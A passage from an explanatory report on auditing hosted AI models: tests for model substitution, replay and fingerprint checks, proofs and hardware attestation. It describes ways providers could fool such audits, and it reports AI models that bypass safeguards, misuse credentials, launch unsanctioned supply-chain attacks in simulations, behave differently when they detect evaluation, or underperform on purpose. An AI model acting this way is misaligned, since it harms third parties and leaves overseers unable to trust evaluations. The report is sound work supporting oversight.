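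To set the limit for this count, the researchers ran the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 plausible configurations, varying the temperature, system prompt, precision and penalty for repeating words. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. For 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and type of request.

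The table shows the test's power with 200 requests, a tenth of which were diverted. Short answers had at most 30 tokens. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default sampling settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Power, short answers (%) | Power, long answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83 | 99 |
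| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89 | 100 |

A substitute model from another developer was easy to detect. The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect, and its long answers from the developer's platform went almost entirely undetected, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted to it. This case is a concern for safety testers because an older release may lack safety training that the new one has.

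The researchers also set the limits for the MMD and rank-based tests high enough to cover all the legitimate configurations. With those limits, neither test had any power against the main substitutes on short answers at this rate. The researchers had adapted both tests to their own setup, with only two answers per prompt for the MMD test, but a separate check with ten answers per prompt gave the same result for Qwen.

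The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 commercial services that Mei and colleagues treated as honest. They classified the services by what the providers stated and by whether each service obeyed the temperature setting, but nobody had independently confirmed which models the services ran. If one of them had been diverting requests to a model closely related to the claimed one, the test might have passed it, and the researchers would have counted the pass as a success.

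The method also depends on a good list of configurations. Without repetition penalties on that list, it would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short answers. Another provider disclosed that it added its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### Testing every authorised configuration

Lu and colleagues propose that a provider should name both the model it claims to serve and the configurations in which it may run that model. The tester collects reference answers in each authorised configuration and compares the service with each set separately. The tester rejects the claim only if none of the configurations can explain the evidence.

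This limits the false accusation rate to 5%, however much data the tester collects. The tester accuses a provider only if the tests against all the authorised configurations reject. An honest provider uses one of those configurations, and the test against that one wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. The limit holds even if the configurations are very different from each other.

The method combines several kinds of evidence. Some come from watching the agent work on coding tasks, and others from separate requests, including a version of the rank-based test for models with published weights. For each configuration g, the combined p-value is

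p(g) = (1 + E) × the smallest of the individual p-values

up to a maximum of 1, where E is the number of kinds of separate request. The factor 1 + E compensates for the extra chances of a false alarm. The claim fails if p(g) is at most 0.05 for every g.

Suppose there are two authorised configurations and E is 1. The table gives made-up p-values for a service that runs a substitute.

| Authorised configuration | Agent's behaviour | Separate requests | Combined |
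|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

The agent's behaviour fits the claimed model with reasoning on, and the answers to the separate requests fit it with reasoning off. No single configuration fits both, so the claim fails. A tester who chose the best-fitting configuration separately for each kind of evidence would accept the claim.

Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models, five of them closed, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. The next table compares their method with the two equality tests for three of the claimed models. "Accused" is the percentage of honest audits that led to an accusation, and "detected" is the percentage of audits of substitutes that led to one.

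| Claimed model | MMD: accused | MMD: detected | Rank-based: accused | Rank-based: detected | All configurations: accused | All configurations: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.2 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 97.5 | 1.4 | 100 |
| Devstral Small | 14.3 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 2.4 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6 | 100 | Needs weights | Needs weights | 2.8 | 100 |

Nearly all the undetected replacements for Devstral were blends of its weights with up to 25% of its predecessor's, which behave almost like Devstral itself. The highest false-accusation rate among the 18 combinations was 7.1%, above the 5% limit, but 84 honest audits are too few to show that the true rate exceeds 5%.

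Behaviour on one batch of coding tasks revealed the version of Qwen without refusals in only about 22% of audits, but adding the separate requests raised this to 100%. A provider who recognises those requests can weaken the test by answering them with the genuine model. In a simulation, the test still detected the missing refusals every time when the provider did this for half of the requests, but only 32% of the time when the provider did it for 90%. For a 4-bit copy, detection fell to 15% when the provider recognised just half. Using tasks that resemble the service's normal traffic makes the coding part of the audit hard to recognise, but does not disguise the separate requests.

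Partial substitution remains difficult to detect. The method usually detected services that diverted half of their traffic. In the hardest case, 30% of calls to GPT-5.6 Sol went to the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and the method detected this in only half of the audits, even with four times as much data. The experiments did not test shares as small as 10%.

Random diversion of calls also limits what any statistical test can detect, because an audit yields no evidence about the substitute unless at least one test call reaches it. With one call in 1,000 diverted and 100 test calls, the chance of that is only about 10%. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, false alarms can add at most 5 percentage points, so its power cannot exceed about 15%.

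The guarantee against false accusations holds only if the list includes every configuration that an honest provider may use and the provider uses the same one throughout the audit. The reference answers must also come from the real model and be collected in the same way as the answers under test. A longer list protects more honest providers, but it also makes a substitute more likely to resemble one of the entries.

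The choice of list matters even more for a safety audit. A service passes if it runs the claimed model in any authorised configuration, and some of these may be less safe than the one the developer evaluated. If a developer measured a 2% failure rate with a protective system prompt, and the list also allows the model to run without it, a pass does not show that the 2% still applies. An auditor can solve this by listing only configurations that have been evaluated for safety. A service running the claimed model with a changed system prompt might then fail, which would be a useful warning.

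### When nobody else has the weights

The rank-based test and the count of unusual answers require the claimed model's weights. For a closed model, only the provider and perhaps a few partners have these, so an outsider has to collect reference answers from the provider's own service. They can then use the MMD test, or the parts of Lu and colleagues' method that don't need weights.

Comparing a service's answers with reference answers works well for checking whether a reseller delivers the same model as the original provider. It can also show whether the original service has changed since the reference answers were collected, but not whether the service matched the evaluated model at that time. Suppose a developer finishes its safety evaluation on 1 March and switches to a compressed version of the model on 10 March. An outsider collects reference answers on 15 March and tests the service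 in June. If nothing has changed since 15 March, the two sets will match however many answers the outsider collects, because both come from the compressed version.

The results for the five closed models have the same limitation. Lu and colleagues accessed these models through a commercial gateway, a company that passes requests on to many providers, and identified them by the gateway's names. The experiments therefore show that the method could distinguish services sold under different names, but not that each service ran the model it was named after. The researchers note that names can be misleading, since DeepSeek announced that requests for its V4 Flash model would temporarily go to V4.1 Flash.

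Token probabilities would give an outsider stronger evidence than text alone, but few providers of closed models reveal many of them. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each step and Anthropic returned none. Probabilities requested now would also describe only the current model.

A better reference would be the answers from the developer's original safety evaluation, if the developer published them with the prompts and settings. An outsider could send the same prompts to the public service and test whether the new answers come from the same distribution. This would reveal changes made any time after the evaluation, provided the service did not treat the published prompts differently. Without the provider's help or a trusted copy of the model, the outsider would still have to trust that the published answers came from the model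 the developer says it evaluated.

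## Can a provider prove which model produced an answer?

A provider can prove which model produced an answer, but only if it supplies more than the text. It can let someone with a trusted copy of the model check the answer, attach a mathematical proof, or run the model on hardware that signs a record of what it ran. These methods give stronger evidence than tests on answers alone, but they are harder to set up, and they don't show whether the model was ever tested for safety.

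### Committing to one model

Before anyone can check which model answered, the provider has to commit to a specific model, which it can do by publishing a hash of the weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single weight gives a completely different code. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write that such a commitment must reveal nothing about the model and must prevent the provider from claiming later that it stood for a different one.

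A commitment alone doesn't prove which model produced a particular answer, since a provider could publish the hash of one model and run another. The provider also has to prove that each answer came from the committed weights.

### Replaying an answer against a trusted copy

A verifier who has the weights can run the model again and compare the results. This is faster than generating the answer, because the provider has to produce one token at a time, while the verifier already has the finished text and can compute the logits for every position at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

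If the provider and the verifier used deterministic software on the same hardware, the verifier could check that every token matches. In practice they often use different GPUs or software, and rounding differences change some of the tokens. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, separates these harmless differences from those caused by using a different model.

1. The provider picks each token with seeded Gumbel noise, as described earlier, and the verifier repeats the draw with the same seed and its own logits.
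2. If the provider returned a different token from the one the verifier drew, the score is the gap between their totals of logit and noise. If the tokens match, the score is zero.
3. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

For a claimed token c and the verifier's token v, the score is

δ = (zᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (z꜀ + T × g꜀)

where z is a token's logit, g is its noise and T is the temperature. If the verifier's top-p setting would have excluded the claimed token altogether, the gap counts as infinite, so the method caps all scores at a maximum.

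In the earlier example of seeded sampling, the totals for "Sorry", "While" and "Sure" were 1.81, 2.03 and 0.37. A provider would score 0 for returning "While", 0.22 for "Sorry" and 1.66 for "Sure". Rounding could plausibly explain the 0.22, but the 1.66 is much harder to explain that way. Without the seed, the verifier could not object to any of the three, because the model sometimes produces each of them.

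To set the threshold, the verifier runs the claimed model honestly, if possible on several types of GPU, and records how large the average scores get.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that ran a compressed model and adjusted its temperature until its answers were, on average, as probable under the claimed model as genuine ones. A test based on average probability then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression. If the provider can choose the seed, it could generate an answer with many different seeds and return the safest one, and the replay would still match. The tester should therefore choose the seed, or both sides should fix it in advance.

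### How small a change can replay detect?

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier, though some of their detailed results are slightly lower. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 99% of tokens matched on every honest setup. For Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, 97% matched when the provider used an older type of GPU and 95% when it used different serving software.

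Compressing Qwen3-30B to 4 bits lowered the match rate to 93%, or about 21 mismatches in 300 tokens, compared with 9 for the honest provider on the older GPU and 15 for the one with different software. The counts alone would be a weak basis for an accusation, so the method also measures the size of each gap.

The next table uses AUC to show how well the average score separates altered versions of Qwen3-30B from unaltered ones. AUC is the chance that a random batch from the altered version scores higher than a random unaltered batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

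| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Saved results for earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The 4-bit result at 300 tokens is slightly weaker if false alarms must be rare. When the researchers counted only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, the figure fell from 0.999 to 0.977, though it reached 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

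The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest batches came from several types of GPU, and the differences between them were about as large as the effect of the change. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept as coming from an honest provider. HuggingFace's widely used program for running models shifted the scores of Qwen3-30B about as much as the 8-bit compression did. The researchers left the program out of the honest group for their main results on this model, so a provider that used it in good faith could fail verification.

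Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies' divergence scores were consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three diverged more. But two of those three used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. As with tests on answers alone, a high divergence score does not show why a service differs.

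Sampling at temperature zero involves no random draw, so anyone with the weights can run this check without the provider's help. However, a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. To make ordinary traffic checkable, the provider must accept seeds and reveal how its software uses them. The check also requires the weights, so the public cannot replay a closed model's answers. The developer can, and this would be a good way to find faults in its own service. In one simulation, the software picked 1% of tokens at random from the few most likely options instead of using the model's probabilities. Token-DiFR detected this fault in Llama 3.1 8B.

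### Fingerprints of the calculation

A slightly altered model usually picks the same tokens as the original, so tokens alone are weak evidence of which model produced them. A provider can give stronger evidence by also sending a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the logits. The verifier runs the claimed model over the same text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

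*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds the fingerprint from the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large activations are a good choice because rounding affects them less than small ones. The method stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the last layer's activations over 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B.

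The verifier accepts the fingerprint if enough of its 128 numbers agree. With the usual BF16 format, it allows up to 38 to have a different exponent and also limits smaller differences. Across several types of GPU and software, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden system prompt produced at least 67, even when the prompt was a short instruction to praise tacos, and using a different model produced at least 125.

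Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy because these gaps are wide, but they tested only fairly large changes. They warn that with this method it is hard to distinguish 8-bit weights from 16-bit ones or to detect slight further training. Missing slight further training matters for safety because it might weaken a model's refusals.

Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, is more sensitive. The provider and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a short list while roughly preserving the distances between activations. The verifier measures how far apart the two lists are. This method detected 4-bit compression of Qwen3-30B with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens.

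This check needs more data when the hardware differs, too. To detect 8-bit compression of saved results with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides had the same GPUs and 7.25 when they had different ones. TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes per token with the same GPUs and 32 with different ones.

Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, or write it by hand, and then run the claimed model over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider has no incentive to do this, because it still has to run the claimed model. But processing a finished text is several times faster than generating it, as they note, so the provider could still save money. A more basic problem for safety audits is that a provider could replace a harmful answer with a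 refusal and supply a valid fingerprint for the refusal.

For this reason, fingerprints work best alongside a check on sampling. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model whose training relied on computers that the organisers did not control. These computers generated answers and sent TOPLOC fingerprints, and the organisers checked the sampling separately. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating. The organisers could also check just some of the answers, chosen at random, because participants who did not know which ones would be checked had a reason to be honest about all of them.

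### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows a set of weights matching a published commitment, and that running them on a given prompt produces a given answer. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights, and the proof reveals nothing else about them. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

It may seem surprising that someone can check a calculation without repeating it, but a simpler example shows how. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two matrices W and X, each with 4,000 rows and columns, gives Y. Repeating the multiplication takes 64 billion individual products. The verifier can instead pick a random row of numbers r and check whether

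(r × W) × X = r × Y

This check takes only about 48 million multiplications, and a wrong Y would almost certainly fail it. In this simple version, the verifier sees both matrices. Zero-knowledge proofs apply related random checks to numbers that the provider has committed to but not revealed.

Producing such a proof is far more work than running the model, partly because the provider has to rewrite every step as equations that fast serving software cannot handle. In zkLLM, an earlier system, two stages took 986 and 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, while Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to produce one. Both papers multiply these times by 2,000 tokens to get about 23 and 18 days for one long answer.

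That is probably too pessimistic, because one pass over a finished answer covers every token, so the provider may not need a separate proof for each. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found that doubling the length of the text raised the proving time for a small model only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, although the texts were just 8 and 16 tokens long.

### Proving only part of the calculation

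Lim and Yong further reduce the work of proving by requiring proof of only part of the calculation. The provider splits the calculation into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. It must always prove the chunks that connect the calculation to the prompt and the answer, and a random draw after the commitment decides which others it has to prove.

For Llama 2 70B, the calculation had 163 chunks. Committing to all of them and proving five took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds without the weights. Two of the five were the compulsory ones at either end, so the random draw covered only 3 of the other 161. If b of these 161 chunks are false, the chance that the draw misses all of them is

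C(161 − b, 3) / C(161, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose 3 items from n. If 80 chunks are false, the draw finds at least one about 87% of the time. A provider that ran another model throughout would probably make most chunks false and be caught quickly. But if only one chunk is false, the chance of finding it is 3 in 161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to find it with 95% probability. A provider that wanted to force a particular answer, rather than save money, might need to falsify only one or two chunks.

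The draw must also be outside the provider's control. If the provider can work out which chunks it will have to prove, it can keep changing a false number until the draw misses the chunks that number affects. In Lim and Yong's measurements of this attack on GPT-2, a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They recommend that the verifier supply a random number only after the provider has submitted its commitments.

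The most important limitation is that the proof covers a fixed reference calculation in integer arithmetic, which always chooses the most likely token, while services normally use floating-point arithmetic. Even a valid proof is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at only about 85% of positions, so a failure rate measured on the floating-point model might not apply to the version in the proof.

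A developer could evaluate the whole-number version and serve that instead, but it is currently much too slow, taking 13.5 hours to process a text of at most eight tokens for Llama 2 70B. The system also does not guarantee that the weights stay secret, and all its measurements used test parameters that would be insecure in real use. The authors' company plans to use the method commercially, so an independent test would be valuable.

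Other projects look for compromises that need less computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes committing to a model's parameters and intermediate results so that a few proofs can replace a full replay. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses vector commitments, which fix a long list of numbers so that the provider can later reveal single entries but cannot change or move them.

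### Checking a random sample of answers

A provider needs to prove only the answers that someone checks, as long as it cannot predict which ones those will be. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of the claimed model. With each answer, it sends a commitment to the logits it recorded when choosing tokens and experts. The records take about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models. The provider can delete them if the user does not request an audit by a deadline.

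Checking individual answers makes it much easier to detect a provider that diverts a small share of its requests. In the earlier example of a diverted model with a higher failure rate, comparing failure rates took about 99,000 answers from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a diversion of 1%. If each check settles whether one answer is genuine, about 160 random checks give the same chance, because

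1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.80

Halving the diverted share then doubles the number of checks needed instead of quadrupling it. This advantage depends on false alarms being very rare. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, an honest provider would look like one that diverted 1% of its requests.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. They encrypt the program's memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a user can then get remote proof, through a process called attestation, that specific, unmodified software is running there.

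When the protected area starts, the chip computes hashes of the firmware and software it loads and signs them with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of software that outsiders have inspected. The loaded software can also hash the model's weights when it loads them and add that hash to the signed statement.

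*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to run safety tests. The provider loads its encrypted weights into the protected area, and the auditor loads encrypted prompts and test software. Neither sees the other's material, and only the overall result comes out. The auditor can therefore use secret prompts that the provider has had no chance to prepare for. The record also includes the test software and its environment, which prevents honest mistakes such as attaching a result to the wrong version of a model.

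Rounding is not a problem here because nobody has to repeat the calculation. But the user has to trust the company that makes the hardware. In this prototype, that company is Amazon, which also operates the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which signature to trust. That would make results harder to fake, but it would weaken secrecy, since a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the weights and prompts.

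Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that exploit such flaws to infer secrets from side effects of a calculation, interrupt protected programs at chosen moments, or give the processor false information about its own memory. Users can reject software versions with known flaws because the signed statement identifies the version, but a fault in the chip itself may be much harder to repair.

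The prototype was also slow. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors because the protected area did not support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the protected area and $0.12 on the GPU imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of ordinary processors without protection. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that support protected computing, but had not built that version.

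### What each method covers

| Method | What it connects to the answer | Who needs the weights | Main cost | Effect of rounding differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, precision, sampling settings and seed | Provider and verifier | One pass over each checked answer | Tolerated up to a threshold; can hide small changes |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Weights, precision and prompt, but not sampling | Provider and verifier | One pass, plus a small fingerprint with each answer | Tolerated up to a threshold; can hide small changes |
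| Sampled proofs (Lim and Yong) | Committed whole-number version, greedy decoding only | Provider | Minutes per proof and a very slow model | None in the proof, but the floating-point model may behave differently |
| Attestation (Schnabl and colleagues) | Hash of the weights and of the software in the protected area | Provider | About 48 times a GPU in the prototype | None, since nobody repeats the calculation |

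Replay is the most practical choice for open models, since anyone can hold a trusted copy. Proofs for large models are still far too slow for everyday use, so attestation seems the most promising option for closed models.

None of these methods automatically covers parts of the service that run outside the checked calculation. If a filter replaces a harmful answer with a standard refusal, a replay would flag the refusal because the model didn't write it, even though the provider acted responsibly. Attestation can miss a real change, since the provider could switch off a filter that runs outside the protected area and the signed statement would stay the same.

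*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proposes a fuller list of hashes, covering the model, the system prompt, the tools and the software that routes requests to them, the model's retrieval sources, and the program that processes answers before users see them. Comparing the expected list with the running service's list shows which part has changed. The list is only as trustworthy as whoever reports it, so the paper suggests that signed records or attestation could replace the plain hashes.

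### Connecting the answer to the evaluation

If a developer evaluates one version of a model and commits to another, it can prove that every answer comes from the second version, but its published failure rate was measured on the first.

To close this gap, the developer has to commit to the model at the time of the evaluation. In the process Luck and colleagues describe, the provider proves to the auditor that the committed model passed, and the auditor may sign the commitment. After deployment, each answer comes with a proof against the same commitment. A customer who trusts the auditor can then confirm that the answer came from the model that passed.

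Schnabl and colleagues make the same connection with attestation. After the audit, the system publishes a signed statement that links the hash of the model, the test software and the test data to the result. When a user later starts a session, the protected area loads the model only if its hash matches the one in that statement. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

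One optional step in their design weakens this connection. If the full model is too large for the protected area, the provider can have it compressed there, audit the smaller version, and then deploy the full model. A signed statement proves that the smaller version came from the full model, but it doesn't prove that the two behave alike. Ferrara's results for compressed models suggest that refusals may stay the same while some kinds of bias change, so the audit of one version is weak evidence about the other.

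The commitment should also cover the rest of the served configuration that the developer evaluated. Otherwise the provider could remove a filter and still prove that the evaluated model wrote every answer.

Even a complete commitment doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. The developer could publish only the best of several runs unless the auditor fixes the number of runs in advance. Luck and colleagues also show that a provider who knows the test data beforehand can train a model that passes the audit but performs badly on new data of the same kind. The auditor should therefore choose fresh prompts after the provider has committed.

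A developer that made no commitment during its original evaluation cannot easily add one later. It can publish a hash of some weights today, but an outsider cannot confirm that those weights produced the original results. If the developer kept the model, it can rerun the evaluation under attestation and compare the new results with the old. The new results would then be tied to the committed version, which the developer could prove it serves.

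## What can auditors and regulators conclude from tests of a hosted model?

A test of a hosted model shows how often one version failed under particular settings at the time of the test. Auditors and regulators usually also want to know whether the public is using the version that passed, and whether it will behave the same way next month. A good test result doesn't establish either, and most published evaluations aren't designed to.

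### Three claims in one number

Readers can interpret a developer's reported 3% failure rate for a chatbot as any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The tested version failed 3% of the time under the stated settings | Prompts, answers, settings and labels, with enough draws for a narrow interval |
| The public service now runs that version with those settings | A commitment to the version made when it was tested, plus proof that current answers come from it, or an inspection of the provider's deployment records |
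| The service will go on failing about 3% of the time | Repeated tests, monitoring of real use and notice of changes |

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A developer may measure the rate correctly and then loosen a filter, exposing users to a higher rate. A service may run exactly the tested version even though the developer's judge missed half of the harmful answers. Proof of which version is running applies only until the next update.

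System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly give test results for a particular version under stated settings. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and clarified which tests it had constructed after training the model. An auditor who cites a system card should therefore keep a dated copy, because the developer can change its description of the evidence as well as the model.

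Technical guidance is little help in drawing conclusions from a score. The NAAIMES guide does not cover how to interpret results or how to test agents.

### Testing a version that is still changing

Outside testers often work before release, on a checkpoint that the developer is still changing. They usually have little time, limited access and few technical details. When the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR, tested GPT-4 before its launch, it said that its results were not enough for a reliable judgment of the launched model. As *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes it, the centre still needed to test "the final version of the deployed model" and do its own fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training, which can bring out abilities that a model does not show by default.)

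Test results can lead a developer to change a model before release, so the released version differs from the one tested. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of two GPT-6.2 models after seeing that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The adjustment was sensible, but refusal rates measured before it don't describe the models the public received. The adjusted models need new tests, preferably with prompts that the developer did not use to choose the adjustment.

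An outside tester can narrow this gap cheaply by sending the same prompts to the checkpoint and later to the released model. In the earlier example, 500 prompts with ten answers each were enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.9 percentage points. If the two sets of answers differ, the tester at least knows the pre-release result is out of date.

### What a test with the filters off shows

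On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's programs depend on. The simulated victims were open-source maintainers, according to the security company Socket (*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, were off.

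The result is good evidence that this version of Astra sometimes attacks targets without being asked to. It does not mean that 29% of public sessions, or even of public hacking tasks, would include such an attack. The scenario gave the model an opportunity that most tasks don't offer, the tested version was not the released one, and the public product has filters. In its report on an earlier test with the filters off, UK AISI wrote that the test conditions were "not reflective of how frontier models are made available to the general public".

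Nobody can work out the public rate from the unfiltered one. In the same simulation, the rate would be about 3% if the filters stopped nine in ten of these attacks, and about 26% if they stopped only one in ten. Regulators therefore need a test with the filters on to measure what an ordinary customer can get. They also need the unfiltered test, because it shows what the model might do if the filters fail or someone gets around them.

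Astra looked more dangerous than Sol in the institute's attack scenario but safer in OpenAI's own tests. Socket reports that OpenAI's simulation of Astra across 54,218 tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about 6 per 10,000 tasks, compared with 73 flags for Sol. The flagged cases included changing a deployment script to get past a safeguard and using a service's credentials to read Slack messages. Both results can be right, since a model may be more careful in everyday work and more aggressive when it has a chance to attack. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials. Anyone who claims that one model is safer than another therefore has to specify the setting.

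### Identical weights, different behaviour

Even proof that the public service runs the tested weights would not guarantee that it behaves as it did in the tests. A model's behaviour depends on its situation, and many models can detect when they are being tested.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, compares six models' success rates on a safety test with their success rates on similar decisions in real use. In the test, an agent works on a long task and meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle that it should respect. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026), a news report that gives the study's figures.

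All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. This is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave well only when someone is checking.

Depending on the model, 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases produced reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Success depended more on what the model thought the test was for than on whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). This makes sense because an agent that mistakes a warning for a planted trick has a reason to ignore it.

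Difficulty, rather than the wrong guess, may have caused the failures in these figures if some test cases were both harder and more like prompt injection. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is much better evidence that the model's belief about the purpose affects its behavior.

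The size of the gap is less certain. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so part of the gap may come from harder test cases. OpenAI also benefits from a finding that its models behave better in real use than in tests, and outsiders can't check the half of the comparison based on private conversations. But the experiment with different stated purposes did not depend on those conversations, and other testers could repeat it.

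For an auditor, a test may be better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them will fail in public. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use, but the scores themselves were far too low.

The error can also go the other way, so a fixed correction would not solve this. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic warned that a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). The test would then make the model look less dangerous than it is. Auditors should at least report how often a model's output mentioned being tested and what purpose it gave for the test, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

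### Predicting what happens after release

OpenAI has tried to predict behaviour in real use more directly, with a method called deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Reviewers or software then count the undesired answers, and OpenAI uses their rate as a forecast. After release, it measures the same behaviour in real traffic to check the forecast.

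For GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports on 13 kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of more than 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In a tougher comparison, against the simple guess that the new model will behave like the old one, the simulation came closer to the real rate in 8 of 11 cases. Coin flips would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so this result is promising but not yet strong evidence.

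Outside testers can rarely use this method because user conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, labs usually cannot share them. It is also harder to use with agents, because a second model has to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

A forecast also stops applying when the provider changes the service, so the auditor has to keep testing. How often depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose a fault lasts d days, an auditor tests on one day in every T days, and the test always detects the fault if it is there. When T is larger than d, the chance of catching the fault is

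d / T

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was available for about four days. A yearly test would have had about a 1% chance of falling within that period, and a weekly test about 57%. The chance of detecting the sycophancy would have been lower, because OpenAI had no test for it at the time. In a later post about long-running agents, OpenAI concluded that testing before release must be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause a model or roll it back.

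### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside the company could settle some of these questions by direct inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since published terms.

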